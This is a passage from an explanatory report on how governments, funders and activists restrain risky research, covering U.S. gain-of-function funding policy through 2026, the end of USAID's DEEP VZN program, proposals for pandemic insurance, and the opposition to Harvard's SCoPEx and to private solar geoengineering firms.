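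Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Within days, other scientists told a federal advisory committee that the pause had halted important public health research, as KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported. Some of the halted work was fairly ordinary. Andrew Pekosz, a Johns Hopkins virologist, had to stop all laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus.

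After the pause ended in 2017, an anonymous committee at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed risky proposals one at a time. In February 2022, one team applied for money to study why certain mutations helped the COVID-19 virus spread. The team argued that its weakened virus could not compete with the strains already circulating, but NIH sent the proposal to the committee. The documents the committee wanted had no template, and the scientists spent hundreds of hours preparing them. In July 2024 the committee rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

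Imperiale looked at a description of the case for Undark. He could not tell whether the work was dangerous enough to need special review, but he thought the process was far too slow. It is a bad sign when a review takes so long that the delay becomes a reason to refuse.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that combined the review of enhanced pandemic pathogens with older rules on research open to misuse. Universities had a year to prepare for it.

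### The 2025 suspensions

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement took more than 14 months.

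Funding stopped much sooner. On May 7 NIH announced it would no longer accept applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research." On June 18 it ended support for such projects in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave scientists until June 30 to find any other projects that fit the definition and ruled out exceptions.

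NIH officials disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. Staff at the institute for infectious diseases identified projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged not dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH defended the order in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, arguing that the staff should not have narrowed the list themselves.

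The longer list stopped much work that had little to do with engineered pandemics. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of infectious diseases, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. Many of the studies looked at how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, to find targets for new drugs and vaccines. Officials had flagged 12 of the grants under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. In his letter to the White House, Memoli listed another 172 awards, on various diseases, for possible suspension.

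### How the 2026 policy works

The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
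- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to farming. This second condition matters because ordinary studies of drug resistance can easily meet the first.

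The policy also restricts "international research of concern." This includes any life science research in a country of concern, however harmless, and research elsewhere outside the United States by institutions or people on a government list. It also includes potentially threatening research in countries whose safety oversight falls short of American standards. The rules for federal money are:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
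|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | only after a national review body confirms that it does not meet the definition above |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

A proposal goes through several reviews:

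1. The lead scientist decides whether the work might be dangerous gain-of-function research and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the university or company certifies the application.
2. If it might be, the scientist and a committee of at least five qualified people at the institution analyze its risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is interested in funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiment as needed to keep it outside the prohibited category.
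4. A single national body, made up of officials and outside experts, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. The agency then decides.
5. Once the work begins, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year. If it starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientists must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

In an emergency, or for national security, agency leaders can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. Unlike the committee it replaces, the national body has to disclose its members' names and publish an annual report.

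A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for federal life science money for up to five years. Failing to notice and report an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalties. Officials may also hold an employer responsible for a scientist's violation. Institutions must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them for fraud if they lie.

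These rules give scientists a strong reason to declare a project risky whenever they are unsure. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is *not* risky, and a wrong statement could end a scientist's career. Declaring a harmless project risky only delays it, although the delay can be long, as the earlier COVID-19 proposal shows.

Most of this system was not yet running in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the national body existed and agencies had published guidance. The policy gives the deadline for that guidance as 120 days in one place (November 17, 2026) and 180 days in another (January 16, 2027). In late November, about 17 months after the suspensions began, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged work as paused and told its researchers to watch for the guidance.

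### What it leaves free

The policy does not prohibit work done without federal money. A university that receives federal life science grants must also look for dangerous experiments among its privately funded projects and report them once a year to its main federal funder, but it may continue them. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, with a warning that refusal could hurt its chances of getting federal money later, which matters little to a company that never wants such money.

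The 2025 order directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for governing research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The 2026 policy instead leaves this to a working group from several agencies, and acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by Americans would require a new law. The NIH guidelines of 1976 also did not cover research without federal funding, and Congress never passed a law to do so.

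The Federal Select Agent Program already regulates private laboratories. It controls who can possess, use and transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins, whoever pays for the research. But it covers only the microbes and toxins on its list, so it can miss new threats.

The main bill in Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk life science research. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The act would make the funding rules harder for a later president to remove, but they would still not apply to privately funded laboratories.

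The policy also exempts purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new forms of a dangerous microbe, unless the research involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the microbe. A group of agencies will monitor the use of AI in this field, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

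DNA suppliers could provide another form of control. Under separate rules, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from companies that follow a national screening policy by July 2027. In June 2026 a group of technology executives and scientists asked lawmakers to make screening mandatory for online orders. That would also affect private customers, who are not bound by grant conditions.

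### Persuading a funder to drop a program

The US government also ended one large project without a general rule. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million program to find unknown animal viruses that might one day infect people. Washington State University was to lead it, with partners in Kenya, Senegal, Peru, Vietnam and Thailand. They planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. An earlier USAID program, PREDICT, had found about 1,200 new viruses.

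Critics worried that DEEP VZN could start a pandemic rather than prevent one, even though it was not designed to make viruses more dangerous. They feared that people could get infected while looking for viruses in the wild or handling them in a laboratory. In December 2021 two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to shut it down. A third official later raised concerns with her staff. Power agreed to review the program, the BMJ Group reported.

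Senator Jim Risch, the top Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that USAID, as a development agency, should not hunt for viruses and lacked the controls to do it safely. Risch says in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that he also held up all of DEEP VZN's funding. In July 2023 USAID quietly told Senate aides that it was closing the program, citing its "relative risks and impact."

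The university's researchers admitted the work carried risks but said the program would have helped scientists abroad do necessary disease surveillance more safely. *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (Donovan Smith, 2023) reported that Tom Kawula, who directed the university's global health school, blamed politics. Kawula may have been partly right, since Risch's hold on the money gave USAID a practical reason to give up. But the first people to urge closing the program worked for the same Democratic administration as Power, which makes a purely partisan explanation unlikely.

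Closing the program took about 19 months from the first private warning, and the partners had spent only about $7.6 million. They had not yet received permission to begin fieldwork, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. One agency controlled the budget, and the program had no samples to guard or long-running experiments to abandon. Persuading a funder to close a program is much harder once hundreds of people depend on it. Other funders could still pay for the same kind of work after the closure.

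### Making laboratories insure against a pandemic

A grant covers salaries and equipment but not the harm that an escaped virus could do to people elsewhere. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed requiring any laboratory doing research with potentially catastrophic consequences to buy insurance against the damage it might cause.

In a later working paper, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues combined this with strict liability, a legal rule that makes someone responsible for damage even if they were not careless. Strict liability alone would do little here, because a laboratory can lose no more than it owns. A claim for a few billion dollars would bankrupt a university just as a trillion-dollar claim would, so the university has no financial reason to care about the difference. An insurer would have to consider the possible loss in advance and charge the laboratory for it.

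As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two methods could answer the same scientific question. The riskier one costs $1 million a year and has a one-in-a-million annual chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage. The safer one costs $1.5 million, but its chance of causing the same disaster is one in a billion. The insurer charges the average loss it expects, ignoring its own costs and profit:

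| Annual cost | Riskier method | Safer method |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Premium with full cover | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Total with full cover | $11,000,000 | $1,510,000 |
| Premium with cover capped at $10 billion | $10,000 | $10 |
| Total with capped cover | $1,010,000 | $1,500,010 |

The riskier method is cheaper without insurance, but with full cover it costs about seven times as much as the safer one, so a funder would need a very good reason to choose it. No ban is needed, and scientists still choose what to study. Insurers would also have a reason to study the danger carefully and offer discounts for better precautions.

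No insurer can fully cover this research. Pielke reports in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* that he asked some leaders in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, whether they could cover it. They said they could, except for losses big enough to threaten their companies' survival. One estimate puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at $16 trillion, about 25 times the $638 billion of capital in the whole reinsurance market in 2022.

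Cotton-Barratt's answer is to limit the required cover, perhaps to some billions of dollars, which he thought would still make laboratories more careful. But a $10 billion cap cuts the premium for the riskier method to a thousandth of its full price, which makes that method the cheaper one again, as the last two rows of the table show.

Capped insurance works better against smaller, more likely accidents. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a high-security British laboratory. An outbreak of the disease in 2001 had cost £8 billion. If a laboratory had a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an accident costing $1 billion, its premium would rise by $1 million even with the cap. Many precautions against such an accident would also help prevent a pandemic.

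Insurers might also refuse because they have few past accidents to learn from and because, as Pielke points out, many of the people qualified to estimate the risk work in the field that would have to pay. Cotton-Barratt replied that insurers sell cover against terrorism, which may be even harder to predict. But American insurers have done so since 2002 with a federal promise to share very large losses, which suggests that pandemic cover would need a government guarantee too.

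Victims would also have to show which laboratory caused the outbreak. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, so even if it came from a well-insured laboratory, victims might never have been paid.

The Global Priorities Project, which published the working paper, offered an alternative that avoids several of these problems. Experts would estimate the expected damage from each project, and the laboratory would pay that amount to the government or another public body. The charge would not depend on what an insurer could afford or on proof of blame afterward, and it could cover the risk that someone steals or misuses the results. In the example, the riskier method would still cost $11 million. But that figure would depend on an official estimate of a tiny probability, which scientists and politicians would have strong reasons to dispute.

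Unlike a condition on grants, either scheme could reach private laboratories. But that would take a law, which American governments have struggled to pass, and other countries could ignore it. The 2026 policy does not require insurance.

### Quick to impose, easy to undo

A funding rule takes effect much faster than a law. NIH acted two days after the 2025 order and suspended projects within about six weeks. The Risky Research Review Act passed a Senate committee in 2024 but failed to become law and had to start again. A grant also lists an address, a budget and the person in charge, so officials know whom to stop.

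The same speed makes the rules easy to reverse. One administration paused the research in 2014, and the next lifted the pause in 2017. The day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it, after institutions had worked out how to comply. A future president could remove the 2026 policy in the same way. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, so some change is likely even without a new president.

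Repeated changes also discourage researchers they were never meant to stop. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, told Undark that reviewers' expectations can shift with politics or bad publicity, sometimes two or three years into a student's project. Her colleague Seema Lakdawala had a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses confiscated in 2017, when her university's safety officers came to the laboratory with police. The university later acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous, Lakdawala said, but by then she had heard from the FBI and hired a lawyer. She now avoids some experiments that she thinks could matter for public health.

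### Vague rules and harmless work

Critics of the 2026 policy mostly object to its definitions. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called them too broad and said the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" work was ambiguous. The difference matters because dangerous work gets no public money, while potentially dangerous work can get it after review. A reviewer has to decide whether the risk of a forbidden outcome is "substantial" or the outcome merely "could potentially" happen.

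The policy could also cover a very wide range of research. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy applied to all biological agents. The definition includes threats to plants and animals, so a study of how a crop fungus becomes resistant to fungicides might qualify if large harvest losses were possible. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits for new medicines against the possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition.

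Supporters reply that a precise list would leave out whatever scientists think of next. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the riskiest experiments, praised the broad approach for this reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. This is a good point, but a broad definition still needs clear criteria. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria and publish them. Such criteria might have kept some of the tuberculosis grants out of the 2025 suspensions without exempting any disease from review.

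### Would the country be less prepared?

Scientists also argue that the restrictions could leave the United States less able to handle a natural outbreak. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. In a July 2025 letter, ASM and other organizations had argued that the suspended projects were already under close scrutiny.

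The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, thinks some experiments are too risky to do at all. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and promised continued support for work that protects public health. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

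In August 2026, two scientists defended gain-of-function research in a newspaper. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenged them to name one case where the dangerous kind had helped produce a test, drug or vaccine. He supports research on natural viruses and thinks it would be irresponsible not to study them. Kawaoka's claim about vaccine stockpiles is only a partial answer, because it concerns a decision to stockpile a vaccine rather than the development of a new one.

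Critics of the research have the better case on the most dangerous experiments. The possible harm is enormous, and defenders have not produced a clear example of the benefit in 15 years. The argument about preparedness is much stronger for the ordinary work that broad rules interrupt. Tuberculosis, for example, is already here, and delaying a study of it can also lead to deaths.

### Will the work move abroad?

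Federal funding rules apply to scientists abroad only if they use American money. An anonymous researcher whose project went through the 2017 review process told Undark that "these rules aren't everywhere," and wondered who would do the work if Americans did not, and under what rules.

Imperiale estimates that only about a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest experiments, a handful of them in the United States. If "a handful" means five, American funding reaches roughly 40% of the dozen, plus any foreign laboratories it supports. Nobody has published a count of the experiments that moved after 2014 or 2025, or of the truly dangerous ones that the rules stopped. GAO recommended in 2026 that the health department publish the number of higher-risk projects it supports, which would at least be a starting point.

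Dangerous virus research needs expensive secure laboratories and trained staff, and it offers investors little prospect of a product. This should limit how much of it moves to private funders or other countries when public money is cut. Private donors kept American embryo research going without federal money, but that work promised cures and had patients to campaign for it. Virus research is more likely to move if another government wants the results or competes with the United States in biology.

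The policy calls on other countries to end such research, whoever pays for it, but so far this is only encouragement. It may have some influence because many foreign institutions want American grants and partners. It is unlikely to have much in China, where many Americans suspect COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident.

### The quarrel over COVID-19

Many experts accept that the pandemic might have started with an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had used NIH money to study coronaviruses. People disagree about whether any of that work counted as gain-of-function research. Fauci and Francis Collins, then the NIH director, took part in private discussions in 2020 in which participants acknowledged that a leak was possible. When a lawsuit made the discussions public more than a year later, many people saw a cover-up, and laboratory safety became a partisan issue.

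That anger gave the cause political force it had lacked when only a few worried epidemiologists supported it. It also tied the rules to the unresolved question of whether a laboratory accident had happened. The administration released the 2026 policy the day before Fauci testified at a bitter Senate hearing. Critics complain that the policy punishes American laboratories for an accident that, if it happened at all, happened in China.

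The case for restraint does not depend on where COVID-19 came from. Even if it came from an animal market, an engineered virus could still escape from a laboratory, and the CDC's accidents in 2014 happened years before the pandemic. But strong evidence of a natural origin could make the restrictions look like a mistake to voters and politicians. A Democratic president might also drop them simply because Trump adopted them.

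There is still some agreement across party lines. A Democratic administration issued the 2024 policy and decided to close DEEP VZN, and only two senators voted against the Risky Research Review Act in committee. Lipsitch, who had criticized this research for more than a decade, cautiously supported Trump's 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

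## Solar geoengineering: local objections and the move to private firms

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Nobody has done it on a scale that could change the climate, and people disagree about whether research on it is dangerous or overdue. American officials limited risky virus experiments by refusing to fund them. Harvard University's geoengineering experiment, SCoPEx, had funding, but Indigenous people near a planned test flight opposed it, as did campaigners who had fought geoengineering for years.

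SCoPEx ended in 2024 without releasing any particles. By then private companies had started their own work, and they told the public much less about it. If SCoPEx's failure to go ahead helped prompt that private work, local opposition may be a poor way to restrain research, because it most easily stops the scientists who work in the open.

### Copying a volcano

The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread tiny reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 15 million tons of sulfur particles into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by a little less than 1°C over the following year, according to Legal Planet's *A dangerous disruption* (2023). Doing this on purpose would take an estimated millions of tons of particles and $10 billion to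 $20 billion a year, which many governments could afford alone.

Sulfur particles have known drawbacks, including damage to the ozone layer, and cooling the planet would not restore the old climate. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes one long-running set of computer models in which geoengineering held temperatures steady while carbon dioxide kept rising, but average rainfall fell. In another, geoengineering offset the warming but caused extreme changes in some regions' rainfall and temperature.

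The particles also fall out of the air fairly quickly, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a financial collapse stopped the flights after several decades, the planet would rapidly warm by about as much as the particles had been cooling it. Researchers call this termination shock.

### Why people fear the research itself

Few opponents think a small experiment would hurt anyone. In Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish government on planned SCoPEx test flight*, environmental groups wrote that the danger lay in a slippery slope toward using the technology, "not in the research itself". Once the technology existed, they argued, powerful interests could deploy it without anyone else's consent. They also thought the prospect of a cheap fix was already giving companies that profit from carbon emissions an excuse for delay.

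The likelihood of unilateral use is debatable. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes Harvard research that found rogue players unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. However, Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies are increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. Both could be right, since a great power acting alone would not be a rogue player in the usual sense.

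Some evidence supports the slippery slope argument. The research group Reflective has published a plan in which small experiments lead to a release of about 25,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide over one season. Reflective says this would be too little to affect the climate, but it is more than 12 million times the largest release that Harvard planned.

Supporters of research reply that ignorance is more dangerous than research, because some government may try geoengineering if climate change becomes bad enough, whether or not anyone has studied the side effects. Experiments could also reveal reasons not to use the technology. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory that led SCoPEx, warned that gaps in current computer models might make geoengineering "look too good."

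The two sides mostly disagree about whether governments would use the research results wisely. Better measurements can't settle that, although they can show what the particles do to ozone.

### Two kilograms of chalk

Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) in 2014. A balloon would carry instruments about 20 kilometers up and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. Propellers would mix the particles into a body of air about a kilometer long and 100 meters wide. The balloon would then move back and forth through this air, if possible for more than 24 hours, to measure how the particles scattered light and reacted with other chemicals.

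Calcium carbonate had looked less harmful to ozone than sulfur in the laboratory. But it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knew how it would behave there. The researchers might also have tested sulfates, using less than an airliner emits in one minute of flight.

The team was unusually open. It published its plans, refused anonymous donations and took no money from donors whose wealth came mostly from fossil fuels, unless they could show they had no conflict of interest. Key members promised not to seek patents. In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee to review the project's safety, finances, legality, scientific merit and dealings with the public, and the researchers agreed not to fly without its approval.

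### The flight that would have released nothing

The first flight was due to leave from a space center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. It was meant to test the balloon's steering, power and communications, and would not have carried the equipment for releasing particles. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the site, confirmed this in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021).

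Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and northwestern Russia. Nobody from Harvard had told the Saami Council, which represents them, about the flight. The council heard of it in early 2021 from an Indigenous network in the United States and the ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering. That February the council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for allowing SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else. They cited termination shock, the threat to emissions cuts and the lack of consultation.

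In *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021), David Keith, one of the project's leaders, said that most climate scientists did not share the council's view of the risk. He said the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the Swedish government, and had offered to talk to the council after it raised concerns. Åsa Larsson-Blind, the council's vice president, agreed that the flight itself carried little risk, but said the council had turned down the meeting because a dialogue would look like a negotiation, as if the tests could go ahead after "some adjustments."

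In March the advisory committee recommended engaging the public in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The Swedish Space Corporation then called off the flight, with Harvard's agreement.

*Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute, blames the outcome on Harvard's failure to consult the Saami. It contrasts SCoPEx with an Australian project that sprays seawater to brighten the clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. The Australian project's researchers got the consent of the local Indigenous organization, which sent an observer, and their experiment went ahead.

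Consultation might not have saved the Swedish flight, though. The council objected to the purpose of the research, and the study itself points out that Indigenous groups have learned to refuse early because they rarely get a second chance. The Australians were also trying to protect a nearby reef, while Harvard had no comparable local benefit to offer Kiruna.

### The end of SCoPEx

The campaign extended beyond the Swedish flight, and more than 30 Indigenous organizations signed a letter asking Harvard to abandon the whole project. The team suspended work in August 2023, and in March 2024 its leader, Frank Keutsch, announced that he was giving up the experiment. Harvard expected to use the balloon platform for research unrelated to geoengineering, according to the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

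According to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, Keutsch said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues." He did not say that the opposition had forced him out. The opposition clearly stopped the Swedish flight, and three years without a flight probably made the project less attractive, but the decision to end it may have had other causes.

Two months later, the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously stopped another experiment. Researchers from the University of Washington had been spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier to study cloud brightening. They had checked that this was legal but had not told local officials what it involved. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) reports that independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Talati, who served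 on the SCoPEx committee, thinks that even Harvard set up its oversight too late, after it had designed the experiment.

Open research has produced few completed outdoor experiments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* cites a list of 14 outdoor experiments completed, canceled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which researchers had completed only three.

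### Balloons for sale

In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, released balloons filled with sulfur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. It had no advisory committee and had not asked for public support. It sells "cooling credits," claiming that each gram of the gas offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. More than 870 people have bought them, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, although many experts doubt that the credits are useful.

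The Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering, and Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada and California. Poulin (2026) still describes the ban as an announced intention. Inside Climate News noted in *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to correct its statement that Mexico had banned the company.

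Luke Iseman, one of the founders, told Michigan Public (2024) that "people, including me, will just game" regulations unless they are "holistic."

After the EPA demanded information in April 2025, Make Sunsets disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide in total. That contains roughly as much sulfur as an airliner emits on one flight across the Pacific, so it can't have cooled the planet measurably, but it is about 50 times the maximum planned for the SCoPEx experiment. Make Sunsets was still launching balloons in February 2026, but by December it had only 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

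### Stardust and the British program

Stardust Solutions is a more serious business. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023. In October 2025 it announced raising $60 million, the largest investment in a solar geoengineering company, which brought its total to $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Stardust is developing its own reflective particle and equipment to spread it from aircraft and monitor the results. It hopes to sell the system to governments.

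Yanai Yedvab, one of Stardust's founders, argues that governments may decide in ten years that they need the technology, and that it would be irresponsible not to have it ready (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). Critics object more to the company's secrecy than to that argument. When Talati wrote in December 2025, Stardust had published no peer-reviewed research, had no outside oversight and was already lobbying the US government. It had promised to publish its findings in early 2026.

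Stardust, a private company, planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). It is unclear whether they took place. In October, Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) still called the technology untested.

Public research has also grown. In 2025 a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), committed £57 million to solar geoengineering research. Talati counted 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments, while Poulin gives a later total of 26, running from 2026 to 2029. ARIA appointed an independent committee, which includes Talati, to oversee the work. As a public body, ARIA also has to answer requests for information and respond to criticism from scientists who think it should not fund this research. But the committee has no authority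 over anyone ARIA does not fund.

### Banning something that nobody is doing

American state legislators have acted more directly. They introduced 133 bills in 38 states between 2023 and July 2026, and three states (Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana) adopted outright bans, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026). Florida's law forbids releasing substances into the air to change the weather, the climate or the amount of sunlight.

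Many supporters of these bills believe in "chemtrails," a false theory that the white trails behind aircraft are poisons that the government sprays on purpose. Several bills have nearly identical wording, so Legal Planet's *The politics of geoengineering are getting stranger* (2025) suggested that they had a common source. It also objected to the bills on the grounds that nobody was doing solar geoengineering.

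Most of the bills have failed. In February 2026 the Wyoming House rejected one by 38 votes to 24 (Wyoming Public Media, 2026). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, proposed a national ban in 2025, but her bill had made no progress when she resigned. A similar bill followed in February 2026. But the campaign continues. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a group called The GeoFight that is using lawsuits, donations and social media to win over Republicans.

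These laws show the weakness of restrictions adopted for the wrong reason. They do nothing about the trails that frighten the laws' supporters, which are mostly frozen water vapor. A company can avoid the laws by launching its balloons from the next state, but a university in Florida cannot move so easily. The University of Houston report recommends permits instead of criminal bans, so that states can see what researchers are doing and impose conditions. Alaska has been moving toward permits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

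### Did the work move?

When SCoPEx ended, the economist Gernot Wagner, who once ran Harvard's geoengineering program, complained that responsible researchers were leaving "ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas" (Temple, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Talati also warns that if scientists cannot do this research openly, companies or armed forces will do it in "quieter corners."

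The order of events fits that claim only loosely:

| Date | Universities and public bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Swedish Space Corporation cancels the SCoPEx flight | |
| 2022 | | Make Sunsets launches its first balloons |
| March 2023 | | Stardust's founders start the company |
| August 2023 | Harvard team suspends SCoPEx | |
| March 2024 | Keutsch ends SCoPEx | |
| May 2024 | Alameda stops the sea-salt experiment | |
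| 2025 | ARIA commits £57 million | Stardust raises $60 million |

Both companies started after the Swedish cancellation but before Harvard gave up, so the end of SCoPEx cannot have led to their founding. The cancellation in 2021 might have encouraged them, but nobody has shown that people, money or equipment moved from Harvard to either company. Stardust's founders came from Israeli physics laboratories and say they were motivated by alarm about rising temperatures. Their investors hope for a profit, while SCoPEx relied on university funds and donations. Rising temperatures could have drawn the interest of companies and the British government even if the Harvard balloon had flown. A successful flight might also have helped Stardust by making the field more respectable and supplying free data.

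There is better evidence that public opposition hinders some groups more than others. Harvard cared about its reputation, had promised to listen to a committee and needed a launch site that could handle 600 kilograms of equipment, which few companies could provide. Make Sunsets needs only weather balloons. Stardust does not announce its outdoor work, so people nearby have no chance to object. Opposition can therefore increase the share of work done by secretive groups even if no one moves to a private firm.

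The campaign can also make the remaining scientists less open. Talati reports that some now wonder whether to be less transparent, after seeing how much trouble the open projects had. This harm follows more directly from the campaign than any that can be inferred from the dates.

Both parts of the earlier yardstick, the share of the work that moved and its relative danger, are unknown here. But for people who fear deployment, the relative danger could be high. The Harvard team chose a balloon partly because it was not trying to build equipment for real use, whereas Stardust is. If blocking SCoPEx helped Stardust even modestly, it may have hurt the opponents' cause more than it helped.

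### A norm against all of it

Opponents reply that it is too early to judge them by what companies are doing, and that they always meant to stop more than Harvard's experiment, SCoPEx. The ETC Group's Silvia Ribeiro called the end of SCoPEx a victory and said that stopping open-air experiments had become crucial because several countries were now involved (ETC Group (2024)). On this view, each refusal makes the next one easier, until no respectable institution will do the research.

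The most developed proposal is an international non-use agreement, which a group of academics began campaigning for in January 2022. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy the technology, even if someone else had developed it. They would also oppose making it an accepted policy option in international institutions. Ordinary climate research could continue.

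Campaigners can point to some earlier support from governments. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Opponents call this a de facto moratorium, but it makes an exception for small, controlled studies. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, countries of the Global South blocked what campaigners saw as an attempt to legitimize the technology, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024).

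British funding is a serious setback for such a norm, because a rich democracy is now paying for outdoor experiments that the agreement would forbid. It is also much easier to block a UN proposal than to get governments to sign a commitment of their own.

Still, a norm among governments could influence private companies in a way that local protests cannot. Stardust can avoid a hostile town, but it needs governments as customers. If they all refused to buy, its investors would have little reason to continue funding it. But nearly every government would have to refuse, because one large government could provide all the business Stardust needs.

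## Mirror bacteria: agreement before the technology exists

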